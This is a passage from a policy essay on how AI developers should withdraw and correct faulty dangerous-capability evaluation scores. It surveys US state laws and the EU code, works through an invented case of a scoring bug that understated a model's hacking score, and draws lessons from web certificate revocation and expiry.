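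The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. It requires developers to publish changes to their frameworks within 30 days and a transparency report when they release a model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). They must also report incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours and regularly send the agency summaries of risks from internal use, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

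Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers need one every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Auditors check whether a developer has followed its framework, so they would probably find a scoring fault only if the framework required someone to check the scoring.

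Another Illinois rule may help sooner. It requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns and to summarise those reports for officers and directors every quarter. An engineer whose manager ignores a wrong score can therefore still raise it with the board through these reports.

| Law | Duty to update a document | Duty to notify an authority | Duty to tell others who relied on it |
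|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the code | Update the Model Report in a "reasonable" time | Send it to the AI Office within five business days of approval | None in the safety chapter; firms building on the model should get "relevant" information |
| California SB 53 | Publish framework changes within 30 days; no express duty to correct a transparency report | Incidents within 15 days or 24 hours; summaries of internal-use risk | None, but a ban on misleading statements |
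| New York RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | Incidents within 72 hours | Apparently none, though the regulator can make rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Broadly as in California, with audits from 2028 | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries of internal-use risk | Apparently none |

### What developers and government institutes have agreed

Developers' own frameworks mostly cover changes to a model rather than errors in a test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for a new review when changes in how the company deploys a model make an existing capabilities report inapplicable, but a scoring fault changes neither the model nor its deployment.

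Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says that the company will keep updating a model's safety case after release. But the company writes a safety case only for a model that has reached a critical capability level. If a faulty test placed a model below that level, there would be no safety case to update.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around regular Risk Reports, which are a good place to correct an earlier judgement. But none of these provisions requires a company to write to outsiders who used a withdrawn result.

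Agreements with government institutes are harder to judge. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements giving it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The institute planned to give the companies feedback jointly with its British counterpart. The announcement summarised the agreements but didn't give their terms. The British government published memoranda with both companies in 2025, but these are voluntary and general. If these agreements include a procedure for correcting a shared result, it isn't public. It would be enough to add one clause requiring each side to tell the other within two working days when it doubts a shared result.

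### An invented case: the score that should have been 31%

This case is invented. Larkfield is a large AI developer that has signed the EU code and operates in California. In March it tests a model, Tern 2, on 200 hacking tasks. In each task the model has to break into a practice computer and report a password hidden there. Larkfield's framework requires stricter safeguards for any model that completes at least 50 of the tasks (25%). Tern 2 completes 36 (18%), and Larkfield releases it with ordinary safeguards.

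The scoring program wrongly rejected any correct password followed by a full stop. It marked 26 correct answers as wrong for this reason, so the true score was 62 out of 200, or 31%.

Larkfield could have found the fault before release. The code requires a Model Report to include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five random answers from this test had a 51% chance of including at least one of the 26, although someone would still have had to notice it. An engineer who read 20 of the 164 failed answers would have had about a 97% chance of seeing one. Under the code, companies should also give their testers enough engineering support to find bugs that lower scores artificially.

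**Day 1, Monday 2 November.** An engineer preparing to test another model reads 20 of Tern 2's failed answers and finds that three are correct. If the other failures are similar, the program rejected about 25 correct answers and the true score is around 30%. This is enough for an interim warning, which Ana Ruiz, the chief risk officer, sends that afternoon to the release committee, the AI Office and everyone else known to have used the score: "Tern 2's score of 18% may be too low, and the true score may be above our danger threshold. Please don't use it for new decisions. We will write again by Thursday." Her staff mark the public report "UNDER REVIEW" and save the records of who has opened it.

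**On days 2 and 3,** two people who didn't write the scoring program separately regrade all 200 answers, including the 36 passes, because a program that rejects right answers may also accept wrong ones. At five minutes an answer, this takes each of them about 17 hours. Both count 62 passes.

A product manager points out that 200 tasks are only a sample. The 95% range around 31% is roughly 25% to 37%, so Tern 2 might be barely at the threshold. But Larkfield's framework applies the threshold to the score itself, and the code requires companies to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, so the manager's point is a better reason for caution than for delay.

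**Day 4.** Ruiz withdraws the assessment. The code recommends that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or products, so she has less reason than most of her colleagues to protect the release. A correction would be the wrong label, because the conclusion that Tern 2 was below the threshold is false. She also stops new customers from using Tern 2 with tools that can run programs. Once this restriction is in place, she sends the notice:

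> **WITHDRAWN: Hacking Risk of Tern 2 (assessment T2-07, 9 March).** Do not rely on this assessment. It gave Tern 2 a score of 18%, below our danger threshold of 25%. You may have heard this result described as "well below the danger line". Our scoring program rejected 26 correct answers. The correct score is 31%, above the threshold. Please (1) stop using the old score, (2) reconsider any decision that depended on it, including decisions about other models, (3) forward this notice to anyone you gave the score to, and (4) tell us by 13 November what you have changed. Ana Ruiz, chief risk officer, decided to withdraw the assessment and can answer questions (555 0187).

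**Days 4 to 8.** Larkfield completes its register of relying bodies, which it started on the first day.

| Relying body | What it did with the 18% score | What it needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Release committee | Approved the release with ordinary safeguards | Decide again, using 31% |
| Board | Accepted the committee's decision | Oversee the new decision |
| EU AI Office | Received the score in the Model Report | Review the updated report |
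| California's Office of Emergency Services | Received it in a summary of internal-use risk | Replace the summary |
| Government institutes | Compared it with their own results | Check whether they used the same scoring program |
| Outside reviewers | Agreed that the model was below the threshold | Correct or withdraw their reviews |
| Customers | Cited it when deciding what the model could access | Reconsider that access |
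| Team responsible for Tern 2 Mini | Cleared the smaller model by comparing it with Tern 2 | Test the smaller model fully |

Most of these bodies are easy to find. Larkfield has an email address for every customer but doesn't know which of them used the score, so it emails them all. It also phones the 40 who asked for the full safety report, since they are the most likely to have relied on the score.

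Larkfield needs to talk carefully with the outside reviewers about how they calculated their score. If they used Larkfield's program, their agreement was not independent evidence. If they wrote their own program, it should have produced a higher score, and Larkfield needs to find out why nobody investigated the difference.

**Day 5.** Larkfield's chief executive told a parliamentary committee in June that Tern 2 was "well below the danger line". Ruiz warned him about the problem on Monday. She now tells him in person, "The correct score is 31%, which is over our threshold. Please don't repeat what you told the committee, and write to its chair today." She also telephones the chair of Larkfield's board. Both tell her what they will do, and her deputy checks that the letter to the committee has been sent.

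**Days 8 to 12.** The release committee asks what it would have decided in March if the score had been 31%. Larkfield's framework would have required stricter safeguards, so the committee can't just confirm the old decision. One member argues that people have used Tern 2 for months without a known attack. This is weak evidence because competent attackers try not to be noticed.

Removing Tern 2 overnight would also cause harm, since some hospitals use it to watch their networks for intruders. The committee lets customers Larkfield has vetted keep the model and moves everyone else to an older one until the stricter safeguards pass their tests. If Larkfield had let people download Tern 2, it could not have taken back their copies, and the notice would mainly have warned the people who defend computer networks.

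On day 12, a Friday, Larkfield's managers approve the updated Model Report. The AI Office must receive it by the following Friday, but Larkfield sends it that afternoon. If Larkfield had told the office nothing before the deadline, the office would have learned of the fault up to 18 days after the engineer did.

**Days 30 to 90.** Ruiz's staff ask every body on the register which score it now uses and telephone a random sample of the other customers. They also search for new documents that quote 18%. They find one, a customer's security plan from the previous week, and call its author. The head of internal audit closes the withdrawal on day 90, after receiving the reviewers' corrections and the full test of Tern 2 Mini.

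### Secrecy about dangerous results

Attackers can learn from Ruiz's notice that a model on sale is better at hacking than its developer thought, so she restricted the model before issuing the notice. She also left out which tasks the model completed, because those details might help an attacker and customers don't need them to reconsider their access. She can send them to the AI Office and the institutes through a secure channel.

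Developers can redact documents that SB 53 requires them to publish where necessary to protect public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as public safety allows. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives unredacted Model Reports unless national security law requires redactions.

A company could use secrecy as an excuse to say nothing, so a time limit helps. Under the code, when independent outside evaluators test a model after release, the company may not delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The same limit would suit a company's public correction of its own result. But 30 business days is far too long to leave a regulator or a customer with critical systems uninformed, and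 Larkfield can tell them privately on the first day.

### Later models that inherit the error

The EU code lets companies test a model less if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, and the company must have no other good reason to think it riskier. Larkfield used this rule for Tern 2 Mini, which scored 17% on the hacking test.

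Now that Tern 2's score is 31%, Tern 2 Mini could be about as safe as Tern 2 and still not be safe enough. Tern 2 Mini's score of 17% is also unreliable, because the same program produced it. The smaller model may not even be worse at hacking. If it ends more of its replies with a full stop, and the program rejected 40 of its correct answers as a result, its true score would be 37%.

When a reference model loses its safe status, the code gives the company six months to find another one or assess the later model in full. That is a long time for a model that may be dangerous, especially since companies needn't have outside evaluators test such a model or publish a summary of its Model Report, so outsiders have little chance of noticing a problem. The general duty to update a Model Report when something undermines its justification probably applies much sooner. Larkfield should restrict Tern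 2 Mini as soon as it restricts Tern 2.

The code requires a reference model either to have gone through the full assessment or to have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. So Larkfield could not normally use Tern 2 Mini to clear a third model, and the error shouldn't pass down a long chain of comparisons.

### Scores that software reads automatically

Some programs read danger scores. For example, one of Larkfield's customers might have software that checks a model's score every night and blocks any model at 25% or above. Illinois will make such arrangements easier. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that developers must make the summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, to help others verify claims about models.

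If software reads the score automatically, a correction can reach thousands of systems within hours, provided they fetch the score again. A program that saved the 18% score in March will keep using it until it does. If Larkfield deletes the score, badly written software may treat the blank as zero and classify Tern 2 as perfectly safe.

Larkfield should keep the old entry, mark its status as "withdrawn" and link it to a new entry with the corrected score. Customers' software should check the status before reading the score, and block the model if the score is missing, withdrawn or out of date. Before closing the withdrawal, Larkfield can ask a few customers to run the check while someone watches.

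### Expiry dates and web certificates

Web browsers have relied for decades on statements that can be withdrawn. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate from a certificate authority stating that an encryption key belongs to that site. If someone steals the key, the authority can *revoke* the certificate, but the browser has to learn of the revocation, either from a list or by querying the authority. Browsers that query the authority have usually accepted the certificate if they receive no response, because rejecting it would block many legitimate websites whenever an authority's server failed. An attacker who controls the connection can therefore block the query and keep using the stolen key.

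Website owners are often slow to ask for revocation as well. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a software flaw that could expose websites' keys. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Liang Zhang and colleagues, 2014) found that three weeks later, owners had replaced fewer than 27% of the vulnerable certificates and revoked fewer than 13%.

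Sometimes the authority decides not to revoke. In 2020 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, found a bug in the checks it had made before issuing about 3 million certificates. It revoked some 1.7 million by the deadline but left most of the others alone, because their owners hadn't replaced them and revocation would have broken their websites. Its certificates last only 90 days, so the remaining ones soon expired.

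A certificate expires without anyone having to send a message, because the browser needs only a clock and the expiry date in the certificate. Partly because revocation is unreliable, browser makers and certificate authorities agreed in 2025 to cut the maximum lifetime of certificates. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

An expiry date on a danger score would protect people whom the withdrawal notice misses. Suppose the notice reaches 80% of relying bodies five days after the issuer finds a fault, and the rest keep using the wrong score for a year. On average, each body uses it for 77 days after the fault is found. If the score expires after 180 days and the issuer finds the fault halfway through, the remaining 20% stop after 90 days and the average falls to 22 days.

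The EU code sets something similar to an expiry date by requiring companies to update the Model Reports of their most capable models at least every six months. But companies are exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report. Tern 2 was just as good at hacking in March as in November, so if Larkfield hadn't modified it, the wrong score could have stayed in the report past every six-month deadline. The exemption makes sense if the original assessment was sound, but if it was flawed, the exemption removes a review that might have found the flaw.

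Renewal won't catch a scoring error if Larkfield reruns the test with the same scoring program. It will get roughly 18% again and put a new date on it. Each renewal should therefore include a person reading at least 20 failed answers, or a second scoring program written by someone who hasn't seen the first.

Lifetimes as short as those of web certificates wouldn't be practical. Software can renew a certificate in seconds, but under the code, 20 business days is a suitable period for most evaluations of systemic risk. With a 47-day lifetime, testers would do little except renewals. Six months is more realistic, and a company could choose a shorter period for a score close to its threshold.

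An expiry date should also trigger an action when it passes. Browsers warn users when a certificate expires, but someone reading an old safety report can easily overlook the date on its cover. A company could set its release software to block any model whose danger score has expired, and a customer's nightly check could do the same. Neither check would show that the old score was wrong, so a body that had already acted on it would still need the notice.
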